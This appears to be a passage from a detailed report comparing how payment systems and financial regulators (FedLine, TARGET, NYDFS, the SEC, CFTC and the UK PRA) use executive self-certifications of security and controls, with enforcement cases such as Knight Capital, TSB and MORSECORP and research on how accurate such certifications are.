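- providing information and tools to prevent and detect fraud;
- responding to potential fraud in time;
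- supporting education and the sharing of information;
- learning, evolving and coordinating.

Attestation is one way to promote adherence. The operator of a payment system can collect attestations from thousands of participants that it could never inspect itself. The CPMI left each country to draw up its own plan, although its member central banks committed to encouraging the work. The CPMI's toolkit of the same title followed in October 2019. The Federal Reserve and the Eurosystem now have very different schemes.

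### FedLine

US institutions use FedLine connections to access the Federal Reserve Banks' payment services, such as Fedwire and FedNow. The Reserve Banks announced an attestation programme for FedLine users in October 2020, with the first attestations due by the end of 2021, according to the accounting firm Schneider Downs. The Reserve Banks' *Assurance Program materials due December 31* (2026) gives the deadline for the current round. Every institution that uses FedLine must attest, even if it connects through a service provider.

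A senior manager or executive officer in charge of electronic payments operations or payments security signs the letter. According to the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedLine® Solutions Security and Resiliency Assurance Program Guide*, the officer confirms that the institution has assessed its own compliance with the Reserve Banks' security requirements and has plans to address any failings promptly. The officer does not state that the institution complies, so an officer could truthfully sign for an institution that failed half the requirements, as long as it had plans to fix the failings.

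The letter also has a knowledge qualifier: the officer attests "based on his or her knowledge". The chief financial officer of a company called CU*Answers signed a letter with this wording in October 2024, and it is attached to a copy of the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedLine® Solutions Security and Resiliency Assurance Program Quick Reference* (2024).

Each institution chooses its own assessment method and may scale the work to its own view of its risks. It keeps the results, supporting documents and any plans to fix problems, and sends the Reserve Banks only the signed letter. The Reserve Banks therefore know which institutions have attested to doing an assessment, but not what the assessments found.

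The Reserve Banks decide which users need an independent assessment, and may consider factors such as the products an institution uses, its payment volumes and current threats, according to the Federal Reserve Banks' *Assurance Program Frequently Asked Questions*. An outside firm, or an internal audit or compliance department outside the payments chief's reporting line, can do the assessment. If anyone else does it, an independent third party must review the work. Requiring this only of selected users spares a small institution with few transfers the cost of an assessor, but even the independent findings stay with the institution.

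The scheme seems a weak way to inform the Reserve Banks, but it may be adequate for one of the purposes they list, "executive-level awareness of any gaps". Unlike DTCC, the Reserve Banks also let an institution withdraw an attestation it signed by mistake and complete a new one.

The stronger incentive is probably financial. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 5* (2026), an institution that breaks the security requirements, or fails to assess itself or attest, must bear any of its own losses that resulted from the failure or that it could have avoided by complying. The Reserve Banks can also restrict its access and inform its supervisor. The loss rule applies regardless of what the institution wrote in its letter, and the institution bears more as the damage grows, but the rule takes effect only after somebody has lost money.

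### TARGET

The self-certification form for TARGET, the Eurosystem's set of services for settling payments in euros, requires far more than the FedLine letter does. The ECB's *TARGET Self-certification arrangement for RTGS DCA holders and Ancillary Systems* (2024) covers institutions with an account for settling large payments one by one, and other systems that settle through TARGET. It lists fifteen information security requirements, from access control to cloud computing. Critical participants, whose failure could disrupt the whole system, must also meet six business continuity requirements, such as having a second operating site with a different risk profile.

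The participant marks each requirement "compliant", "non-compliant" or "not applicable". For any requirement it does not meet, it must describe the risks and give a dated plan for fixing the problem, which its central bank evaluates and monitors. A banking group can file one form for several members only if all of them fully comply, so it cannot use a joint form to hide a subsidiary's non-compliance.

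An executive at the level of a chief information security officer or above signs the statement. They certify that the information is true "to the best of the signatories' knowledge and belief", that the statement "has been prepared under their direction and supervision", and that qualified staff gathered and evaluated the information. Because the first certification covers only what the signatories know and believe, it needs to be paired with a duty to inquire, which the other two supply.

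For critical participants, an internal or external auditor must also sign the form. The form does not specify what the auditor should test, and it has no separate wording for the auditor's signature. Read literally, it requires the auditor to certify that the work took place under the auditor's own direction, so the signature would not be an independent check. The Eurosystem presumably does not intend this, and a short statement written for the auditor would solve the problem.

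Other participants need no auditor, but their central bank has a partial substitute. According to the June 2026 revision of the ECB's *Information Guide for TARGET participants*, participants must give their central bank permanent access to their attestation under the security rules of their network provider, such as Swift. Refusing access counts as "major non-compliance". If a participant connects through Swift, the central bank can therefore read an independently assessed attestation, although it covers Swift's controls and not the Eurosystem's own fifteen controls.

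The central banks grade each form by counting the requirements met. A participant that meets all of them is fully compliant. One that meets at least ten of the fifteen, and four of the six if it is critical, has a minor failing, and anything less is a major one. This is easy to apply, but it gives every requirement the same weight. A bank that fails only on access control and incident management has a minor failing, even though those two failures could be enough to let a theft succeed and do more damage.

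The sanctions increase over time, beginning with letters to a senior executive and a report to the supervisor. After one major assessment, or two minor ones in a row, the participant can owe €1,000 a month for each affected account, and a senior executive must sign monthly progress reports. Suspension costs €2,000 a month per account and requires the central bank to approve each of the participant's payments separately, which is a far heavier burden for a bank than the fee. The last step is to close the account. The ECB describes these sanctions as guidance for central banks to apply case by case.

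Most of these sanctions fall on participants that admit a failing. A bank that reports six missing controls may have to pay a penalty, which it could avoid by falsely reporting that every control is in place, unless somebody found out. The ECB treats a false statement as grounds for ending participation, but this deters lying only if there is a reasonable chance of detection, and for most participants no auditor checks the form. The Reserve Banks avoid this problem by not asking for results in the FedLine letter, but they learn very little from it.

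Independent assessment adds most when the underlying statement is specific. An assessor can test a bank's claim that it meets a particular Swift control, and a reader with access can see the result. An assessor may also improve the quality of a FedLine self-assessment, but the recipient still gets only a letter confirming that the assessment took place. The Eurosystem already collects specific statements, so it could gain a lot by extending a properly worded independent check beyond its critical participants, perhaps to a random sample of the others each year, as Swift does with its users.

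| | Swift | FedLine | TARGET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | The user institution; Swift's public guide specifies no rank | Senior manager or executive in charge of electronic payments operations or payments security | Senior executive responsible for information-security risk |
| What the signer states | Level of compliance with each applicable control | That a self-assessment took place and repair plans exist | Compliance with each requirement, with risks and a dated plan for any failing |
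| Evidence | Independent assessment of the controls | The institution's own assessment, which it keeps | The participant's own evaluation, plus access to its network provider's attestation |
| Auditor's role | Internal audit, another independent department or an outside firm may assess; Swift orders external assessments of some users | An independent party does or reviews the assessment only if the Reserve Banks require it | An internal or external auditor also signs for critical participants |
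| Who sees the answers | Counterparties with permission, and supervisors | The Reserve Banks see only the letter | The central bank, which informs the supervisor of noncompliance |
| Sanction | Report to the supervisor; visible status | Liability for resulting losses, restricted access, report to the supervisor | Monthly charges, suspension, loss of the account |

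## What do executives certify to financial regulators, and what follows when it is false?

A payment network can report a careless firm to the firm's regulator or cut off its access. The regulator can fine the firm, and sometimes the person who signed its certification. NSCC relies on that power because it accepts a brokerage's cybersecurity certification to New York State in place of an independent review. Whether this is wise depends on what New York requires executives to certify and what it does when a certification is false.

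### New York's two forms

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) supervises banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and money transmitters. It adopted its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, in 2017. At first, firms could file only a *Certification of Compliance*, in which the board or a senior officer stated that they had reviewed documents and opinions "as necessary" and that, to the best of their knowledge, the firm's programme complied. A firm that had missed one requirement therefore had no form it could truthfully file.

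Since an amendment took effect in November 2023, a firm must file by 15 April each year either a certification of material compliance for the previous calendar year or an acknowledgement of noncompliance, according to the law firm BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It?*. Local insurance agencies must also file one or the other, and *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, from their trade association Big I New York, explains the change to them. In the acknowledgement, the firm identifies every section of the regulation with which it did not materially comply, describes how far it fell short, and either gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that it has finished them. A firm with a gap can therefore meet the filing deadline truthfully, which NSCC's form does not allow.

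The word "material" lets a firm certify compliance despite a minor lapse. This is realistic, since a large firm is unlikely to meet every requirement every day of the year. But the regulation does not define the word, so the firm has to judge for itself whether, for example, forty accounts without a second login step count as minor. NSCC also gets a somewhat weaker assurance from the same filing, because it wrote its rule in 2019, before "material" was added to the New York certification.

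Section 500.17(b) requires signatures from the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer (CISO) or, if it has no CISO, the senior person responsible for cybersecurity. Together, the two signers control the budget and know the systems. The requirement also gives the CISO some leverage, because the chief executive needs the CISO's signature every April and the CISO can refuse to sign until the firm pays for repairs.

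The firm must base a certification on data and documents sufficient to determine and demonstrate that it complied. It must keep this evidence for five years, along with records of which systems needed material improvement and what it did about them. The amended rule does not include the old form's knowledge qualifier. The old form also let signers decide how much review was necessary, but an officer who now signs without sufficient evidence breaks the rule even if the firm complied.

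The five-year file could also help NYDFS prove a case. If a firm recorded in June that a server needed urgent work, did nothing and certified compliance the following April, an examiner can compare the two documents. A firm might write less down in response, but then it would have trouble demonstrating the compliance it certified.

NYDFS refused to make the acknowledgement a safe harbour, so it can still penalise a firm for failings that the firm has admitted. There is a good argument for refusing, because a safe harbour would let a firm skip an expensive control and admit it every April without penalty. But the risk of a penalty gives firms a reason to hide their failings, as it does with TARGET. NYDFS can reduce this problem by being more lenient with firms that admit failings and repair them on time, but firms have to trust it to do so.

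### Penalties for improper certification

NYDFS treats an improper certification as a separate violation from the control failures that made it untrue. Healthplex, an insurance agent and adjuster, is a recent example. An intruder got into a mailbox of more than 100,000 emails containing sensitive information about tens of thousands of people, according to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*. After a migration in 2021, Healthplex had let staff log in to Office 365 through the web without multi-factor authentication. It also had no policy for disposing of sensitive data in its email. It took more than four months to report the incident, according to the National Law Review, although the regulation allows only 72 hours.

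Healthplex had nonetheless certified compliance, on time, for every year from 2018 to 2021. NYDFS found all four certifications improper. In August 2025 Healthplex agreed to pay $2 million and have an independent auditor assess its login controls, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The missing login step followed a migration in 2021, so it can explain only the last certification. The other three were presumably wrong because Healthplex had no data disposal policy, which a signer could have discovered by asking to see the policy.

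In March 2021 the lender Residential Mortgage Services agreed to pay $1.5 million after NYDFS examiners found evidence of a 2019 breach that it had never reported. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments* (2021) treated the case as a warning about inadequately supported self-certifications.

The largest sum came from eight car insurers, which paid a combined $19 million after intruders took driving licence numbers and dates of birth through online quotation forms. *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*, an article from the law firm Wiley, argued that NYDFS looks at the integrity of a firm's compliance programme as well as the breach. Wiley's list of failings that often lead to penalties, republished by Mondaq, includes weak executive oversight and improper filings.

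NYDFS has continued to penalise weak programmes in 2026. In April, two Delta Dental insurers agreed to pay $2.25 million over a breach involving a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, as Pillsbury reported. NYDFS blamed inadequate incident response procedures, according to Insurance Journal's *Delta Dental Insurers to Pay New York $2.25M Over Cybersecurity Incident* (2026). In August, a money transmitter settled for $250,000 over a ransomware attack that encrypted just over half its servers. NYDFS found that the company had not done a good enough risk assessment to base its cybersecurity programme on, according to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026).

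A firm that has not assessed its risks cannot know whether its controls match them, so a missing risk assessment undermines the firm's certification whether or not the regulator lists the certification as a separate violation. Order Express, a money transmitter fined by NYDFS, was small enough to be exempt from part of the cybersecurity regulation. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) therefore treats the case as a bare minimum for larger firms.

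NYDFS settles all of a firm's violations for a single sum, so an executive deciding whether to sign can't easily tell from these cases how much a false certification costs. An outsider can't say, for example, how much of Healthplex's $2 million was for the certifications and how much was for the late report or the missing controls.

The penalties also come late. Order Express paid almost four years after the attack. NYDFS announced the Healthplex settlement more than six years after the end of the first year for which Healthplex wrongly certified compliance. Most of these cases began with a breach, so a firm with equally bad controls that has not had one may still be filing certifications that nobody has questioned. A clearing house that accepts a New York certification instead of a review could rely on a wrong one for a long time.

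In all these cases the companies paid, and NYDFS does not appear to have punished any individual for signing a cybersecurity certification. For now, a false certification in New York puts the company's money at more risk than the executive's. This might change. The Healthplex case does little to test the two-signature rule, because the company's certifications covered years before the 2023 amendment, when the chief executive did not necessarily have to sign.

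### The market access rule

The SEC requires some brokers' chief executives to certify a much narrower set of controls. A broker with *market access* can send orders directly to an exchange, or let its customers do so, and a faulty program can send a great many before anyone notices. Rule 15c3-5 requires such brokers to have controls that stop an order from reaching the market if it looks erroneous or would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must then certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.

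When the SEC proposed that chief executives certify brokers' risk controls, several brokers wanted the chief risk officer, the chief compliance officer or an outside firm to do it instead. Others said the work would take supervisors away from other projects. The SEC kept the chief executive in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), arguing that the risks were too serious to leave to anyone but the most senior management and that certification would promote "meaningful and purposeful interaction between business and compliance personnel". A compliance officer may understand the controls better than the chief executive, but usually cannot order the trading desk to stop using a profitable system.

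The SEC estimated that the rule would apply to about 1,375 brokers. Each broker keeps its certification in its own records instead of sending it to the SEC, and examiners can ask for it. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certification. If a broker skips the tests or signs the wrong wording, it may be years before an outsider reads the certification.

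The SEC also did not prescribe the wording of the certification, although it had done so under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Brokers' chief executives already had to certify each year under FINRA Rule 3130, and the SEC let firms combine the two certifications in one document if it contained the substance of both. Combining them saved some paperwork but probably contributed to mistakes at two firms.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

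Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to different exchanges. In July 2012 Knight installed new code in the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what followed.

The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

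A technician then copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check, and nobody did. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made it worse because those servers also still had Power Peg.

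In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

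Knight's chief executive had signed the market access certification that March. He should have certified that the firm's controls and procedures complied with the rule, but the document said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error, that he had not noticed it and that he thought he was certifying compliance. It still found that Knight had violated the certification requirement, because certifying "to the existence of processes is not equivalent" to certifying that controls comply.

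The SEC was right about the wording, since a firm can have an excellent process for writing controls and still write bad ones. But the more serious problem was the information that reached the chief executive. Had Knight used the correct wording, its certification would have been false, he would have believed it, and the eighth server would still have been running Power Peg.

Before he signed, he received a report with sub-certifications from eight senior employees, all of whom believed that Knight complied. They based this belief on reviews that had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody had considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or whether Knight needed a control to stop it. Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading. Knight fixed that fault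 but did not look for others like it.

The list of controls was itself incomplete when the chief executive signed. Staff were still adding important systems to it, and they had told him so. They did not add one of the firm's trading desks until July, although it had been making erroneous trades for months. Testing every control on such a list leaves the missing ones unchecked. A chief executive without technical training could still have asked which systems were missing and declined to sign until staff had added them.

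Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and software development. The SEC did not charge the chief executive, who had certified the controls, although their failure was one of the most expensive in US brokerage history. He had made an honest mistake about the wording and had at least received a report from his staff, so it would have been harsh to punish him for the certification alone.

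### A chief executive who did not know the rule

In December 2016, six years after adopting the rule, the SEC charged a broker's chief executive over this certification for the first time. He was Paul Davis of Wilson-Davis, a small brokerage in Utah. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Byron B. Barkley and Paul N. Davis* (2016), he had signed certifications for 2012, 2013 and 2014 that the firm had "processes to establish, maintain and review policies and procedures" for complying with securities rules. This wording is almost identical to FINRA's Rule 3130. Wilson-Davis had apparently treated a certification it was already making as covering market access too. The 2014 version mentioned market access controls but still did not state that they complied. The word "processes" in Knight's certification may also have come from Rule 3130.

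The lack of knowledge and review behind the certification was a larger part of the case than its wording. Davis was not familiar with the market access rule and did not know who at his firm was responsible for complying with it. He had not made reasonable inquiries about the annual review, and the firm had done little or no real reviewing. Each year an assistant to the head trader signed a checklist with an entry for testing the market access controls, but had not tested whether the firm's own traders complied.

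The traders had no control that could block an order above a capital limit. The system alerted a trader who entered a single order for more than 9,999 shares but did not stop the order.

Davis paid $25,000 and settled without admitting or denying the findings. The head trader, Byron Barkley, paid a $50,000 penalty and gave up about $77,000 in profits and interest, partly because of improper short sales that the SEC found in the same investigation. Examinations are a routine tool of supervision, and the SEC (2016) credited one by its Denver office with leading to the investigation, which did not require a $460 million loss first.

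Davis was personally liable and Knight's chief executive was not, although Knight's loss was far larger. The most plausible explanation is that Knight's chief executive had received a report from people who had reviewed the controls, while Davis had not asked about a review that barely took place. Two settlements are weak evidence, and the SEC did not explain why it left Knight's chief executive out. Still, an executive can avoid Davis's position with fairly little effort by learning what the rule requires, finding out who is responsible and asking what the review found.

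### Clearing houses' own reports

Clearing houses also have to account for their controls, and US regulators require this in two different ways. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees the clearing houses that guarantee trades in futures and other derivatives. Its *Section 39.10* requires a clearing house's chief compliance officer to prepare and sign a report at least once a year and give it to the board or the most senior officer. The report must describe the clearing house's policies for complying with each of its basic legal duties and each regulation that applies to it, and assess whether those policies are effective. It must also describe any material noncompliance and what the clearing house did about it. The CFTC text as it stood in February 2026 still made the compliance officer responsible for the report and did not require the chief executive to certify it.

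The compliance officer certifies that the report is accurate and complete. A parallel CFTC rule requires the same certification under penalty of law but limits it to the officer's "knowledge and reasonable belief". The word "reasonable" matters because an officer who has made no inquiries may sincerely believe that a report is accurate but can hardly have good grounds to.

This certification covers the report's contents, so a compliance officer can truthfully sign one that describes ten serious failings, and would commit an offence only by leaving them out. The CFTC's requirement therefore encourages the signer to disclose problems, whereas a chief executive certifying under the market access rule has reason to hope there are none. The compliance officer may still be under pressure to play down a failing, because he or she reports to the people whose policies are under review. There appears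 to be no public case of the CFTC punishing a clearing house's compliance officer for a false annual report, so it is hard to say how much the threat of a penalty encourages disclosure.

The SEC's Regulation SCI, which covers the technology of stock exchanges and of clearing houses such as NSCC, requires no executive certification. Objective reviewers must examine the systems at least once a year. At least every three years, the clearing house must also test whether an intruder could get into its network and main systems. Senior management, including the chief executive and the chief technology officer, receives the report within 30 days of the review's completion. The SEC's *Obligations related to systems changes; SCI review* requires the report to go to the SEC and the board within another 60 days, together with any response from management.

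NSCC asks each brokerage for a signed statement that a review took place, but not for the findings. When it reports to the SEC on its own review, it sends the findings without a chief executive's signature. A supervisor that could have only the signed statement or the findings should prefer the findings, because it can ask questions about them. The SEC can read the findings of the few dozen institutions that Regulation SCI covers, but reading every member's findings would be a lot of work for a clearing house with a large and varied membership.

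The SEC can also enforce Regulation SCI without showing that a certificate was false. In May 2024 it announced that Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, would pay $10 million because its subsidiaries had not told the SEC promptly about an intrusion. But without a certificate, the SEC does not have a senior person's written claim about the state of the systems, which would help if it needed to show that a particular executive had misled it.

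### TSB and the supplier that was not ready

British regulators hold executives responsible for controls without requiring a yearly certificate about them. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016. The "certification" in its name is a firm's annual confirmation that certain employees are fit to do their jobs, which has little to do with attesting to controls. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business under their control complies with regulatory requirements. Regulators can also act against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

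In April 2018 TSB, a British retail bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers then had trouble using their accounts. The main supplier was SABIS, a company in the same group as TSB's Spanish owner. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the relationship with SABIS and had assured TSB's board that SABIS was ready for the move.

He should have had doubts. Eight weeks before the move, TSB had still not ensured that SABIS managed its own suppliers in line with TSB's outsourcing policy, according to extracts from the regulator's notice published in The Stack. SABIS had acknowledged a gap in its controls that was proving hard to close, and the two companies did not fully close it in time.

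In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620. The fine would have been £116,600 if he had not settled early, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023). The Bank of England listed three failings. Abarca had not ensured that TSB kept reassessing the supplier's ability and capacity, or that TSB obtained sufficient assurance from the supplier about its readiness. He had also not given enough thought to whether to investigate further before reassuring the board.

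TSB itself had paid a penalty of £48.65 million in December 2022, almost 600 times Abarca's fine, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. But Abarca paid his fine personally, and the PRA published his name with a detailed account of what he had failed to do, which may worry other executives more than the amount.

The PRA penalised Abarca for what he had failed to do before he gave the assurance, and did not have to show that he had lied. The case against Davis was similar in that respect. The SEC took a similar view of suppliers in 2010, after a commenter asked whether brokers could rely on an exchange's assurance that its risk technology worked unless they learned of a problem. The SEC replied that brokers should do their own checks and that relying on a developer's representations was not enough, even if the developer was a regulated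 exchange. A supplier's sub-certification is useful to a senior signer mainly as a list of claims to check.

TSB's case also suggests that a duty to take reasonable steps may do more to hold executives accountable than a signature does, though a signature helps. Abarca signed no regulatory certificate about the supplier, yet the PRA could still identify who was responsible, what he had told the board and what he had not checked. This was possible partly because TSB was a large bank that documented its decisions. In a firm that kept poor records, a signed statement might be the only proof that an executive had claimed anything.

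The law firm Macfarlanes noted in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* that the PRA had made its findings against Abarca for his own conduct. It was less clear how far regulators would hold senior managers liable for their staff's failings. Macfarlanes expected more fines because the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's other main financial regulator, had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, though an investigation can end without a penalty.

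### HealthSouth and the limit of criminal liability

US criminal prosecutors have a harder task than any of these regulators, because section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires them to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer knew the report did not meet the section's requirements. Careless executives such as Davis would not be liable under it.

Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals in Alabama, was the first chief executive to stand trial over such a certification. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Nobody seriously disputed that the fraud had happened, and fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five former finance chiefs. One of them, Weston Smith, admitted to certifying a false report. Several of them testified that Scrushy had directed the fraud. He maintained that his subordinates had deceived him, and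 in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts.

Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can be certain why this one acquitted Scrushy. The defence had attacked the witnesses as admitted fraudsters who hoped for lighter sentences, and the prosecution had little documentary proof of what he knew. His signature showed that he had vouched for the accounts but not that he knew they were false, which was the point in dispute. The certification was much more useful against Smith, who admitted that he had known.

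The acquittal did not end Scrushy's liability for the fraud. He settled with the SEC for $81 million in 2007, and in 2009 an Alabama judge, ruling without a jury in a shareholders' lawsuit, ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. A civil court needs to find only that a claim is more likely true than not. Executives can more plausibly claim not to have understood the details of cybersecurity than those of the company's profits. For a false statement about cybersecurity, a civil penalty for failing to inquire is therefore probably a more realistic threat than prison.

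## How accurate and informative are self-certifications?

Enforcement cases prove that some executives sign false certifications, but they cannot show how common this is, because most cases begin with a breach or a large loss. To estimate an error rate, researchers need firms known to have had bad controls and a record of what each firm certified at the time. They have both for accounting controls, because a company that corrects its published accounts often has to explain why its controls missed the error.

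### What firms with bad controls had certified

Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, management cannot call its controls over financial reporting effective if they have a material weakness. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had *restated* their accounts, meaning they published corrected figures, and that had weak controls when they made the original errors. The control reports that accompanied the original accounts should all have disclosed a material weakness, but only 32.4% did. In most cases, management reported that the controls were effective and the auditors agreed. The share of reports that disclosed a weakness fell over time.

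A later study by the same two researchers and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 had reported a material weakness before they restated, 314 acknowledged weak controls only when they restated, and the remaining 211 did neither. Of the 448 companies that admitted a weakness at some point, only 30% had warned investors beforehand. The two samples probably overlap, so the later study does not independently confirm the first result.

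The American Accounting Association (2017) reported a similar proportion for fraud. Researchers went through some 14,000 auditors' opinions on controls at large and mid-sized companies, and found that a report of a material weakness had preceded 36 of 127 later revelations of fraud, or 28%. (The association also counts 127 weakness reports that fraud followed, which is hard to square with the 36, so the figure needs some caution.)

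Companies that disclose weak controls tend to do so only after errors in their accounts have surfaced. Moody's, the credit rating agency, found that 72 of the roughly 3,600 corporate clients that reported in 2006 disclosed material weaknesses, and 92% of those 72 had already had to restate their accounts or make a material correction during the audit (Treasury & Risk, 2007). Something similar seems to have happened in 2021, when the share of adverse control reports in the finance industry rose from 9.5% to 18.8%. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* attributes the rise to regulatory guidance that led to a wave of restatements by SPACs, which are shell companies that list on an exchange in order to buy a private business. The restatements probably revealed weaknesses that already existed.

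A report can be wrong because managers missed a weakness or because they hid one. Rice and Weber found signs of both. Companies were more likely to report a weakness if their auditors had put in more effort, which suggests that some weaknesses go unreported because nobody looks hard enough. But companies were less likely to report one if they needed to raise money or paid their auditors more for work other than the audit. Neither should make a weakness harder to find, so some companies may have hidden theirs. Companies that had recently changed their managers reported weaknesses more often, perhaps because a new finance chief can attribute them to a predecessor.

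The 32.4% figure covers only companies that restated. Companies that found a weakness early, disclosed it and fixed it may never have needed to restate, so the sample would miss them and make companies with weaknesses look less candid than they are. The sample also leaves out companies that hid a weakness and never had to restate, which would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which group is larger.

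### What auditors found that managers had not

Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham used samples from several audit firms for 2004 and 2005 to examine who had found each control deficiency. Auditors had found 72% of them and managers the rest, according to Bentley University's *The Value of Auditor Testing of Internal Controls*. When managers found a deficiency, they often classified it as less severe than the auditor did.

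How managers grade a control flaw matters as much as whether they find it. Only a material weakness obliges management to report that controls are ineffective, so a manager who grades a serious failing one level lower can still report that they are effective. Bedard and Graham found that many companies with clean audit opinions had numerous control flaws. Those opinions may still have been correct, since a company can have many minor flaws and no material weakness, but this means that "effective" controls are not necessarily in good order.

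There are reasons to discount the 72%. Section 404 was new in 2004, many managers were testing their controls systematically for the first time, and some may have left the hard parts to the auditors they were already paying. Auditors also have reasons to grade severely, because they may have to defend a clean opinion in court. Still, inexperience probably doesn't explain all of a gap this wide. The 72% is also a share of only the deficiencies that somebody found. Auditors had approved most of the wrong reports in Rice and Weber's sample, so an outside check catches much of what managers miss, but far from all of it.

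Another way to measure the auditor's contribution is to compare companies that need an auditor's opinion on their controls with exempt companies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, found in *Internal Controls* (2013) that exempt companies had restated their accounts more often. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Among exempt companies, 41 of 56 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%). In a sample this small, the difference could be due to chance, and GAO warns against generalising from it. Exempt companies are also mostly smaller, and small companies often have weaker accounting departments whether or not an auditor checks them.

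The same GAO report found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. This is a real burden for a small company, and the SEC's 2026 proposal would spare many more companies this cost.

### A score of 104

There is much less evidence about cybersecurity, but one recent case allows an unusually exact comparison. MORSECORP, a software company in Massachusetts, had contracts with the US Army and Air Force that required it to implement a list of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. In January 2021 it sent the Defense Department a self-assessed score of 104 for its implementation of these controls, on a scale from -203 to 110.

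In July 2022 an outside consultant told MORSECORP that its cybersecurity score was -142, not the 104 it had reported to the Defense Department, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The difference of 246 points is almost four fifths of the whole scale. MORSECORP did not correct its reported score until June 2023, eleven months later and three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

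The facts MORSECORP admitted do not show whether anyone believed the score of 104 when the company submitted it. Until that month, the company had no consolidated written plan for each relevant system showing how it met the security requirements, and controls are difficult to score accurately without one. The original score may therefore have been a careless guess. Leaving it in place after July 2022 is much harder to excuse. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), this was the first settlement under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government, to be based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one.

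MORSECORP's head of security, Kevin Berich, exposed the problem by suing the company and its chief executive in January 2023 (Foley & Lardner, 2025). He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. His share was $851,000. If he had not sued, the Defense Department might still have the company's score of 104 on file.

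The MORSECORP settlement shows how wrong a self-assessment can be without the recipient noticing. If the Defense Department had asked only whether the company complied, nobody outside it could have seen how large the error was. One settlement is not enough to estimate an error rate, however, and prosecutors naturally prefer cases where the error is glaring.

### How much a clean report tells its reader

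Certifications can be inaccurate fairly often and still be informative, as long as weak firms report effective controls less often than sound ones. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 firms have a material weakness, that 32.4% of them admit it (Rice and Weber's figure), and that all 800 sound firms report effective controls. Then 935 firms report effective controls, and 135 of them have a material weakness. A firm with a clean report therefore has about a 14% chance of being weak, compared with 20% for all firms.

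The clean report therefore gives the reader only a little information. An admission is close to conclusive, because firms have little reason to confess to weaknesses they do not have. NSCC's form does not allow an admission, so it excludes the more informative of the two answers. The 20% is only an assumption, and the firms in Rice and Weber's sample also had auditors, so a certification that nobody outside the firm has checked is probably even less informative.

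### The oath of August 2002

In June 2002, shortly before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. Investors then had to decide how much weight to give these sworn statements. For 688 of the companies the deadline was 14 August, and more than 95% of them certified their accounts in time. The rest were all either bankrupt or in accounting trouble that the press had already covered.

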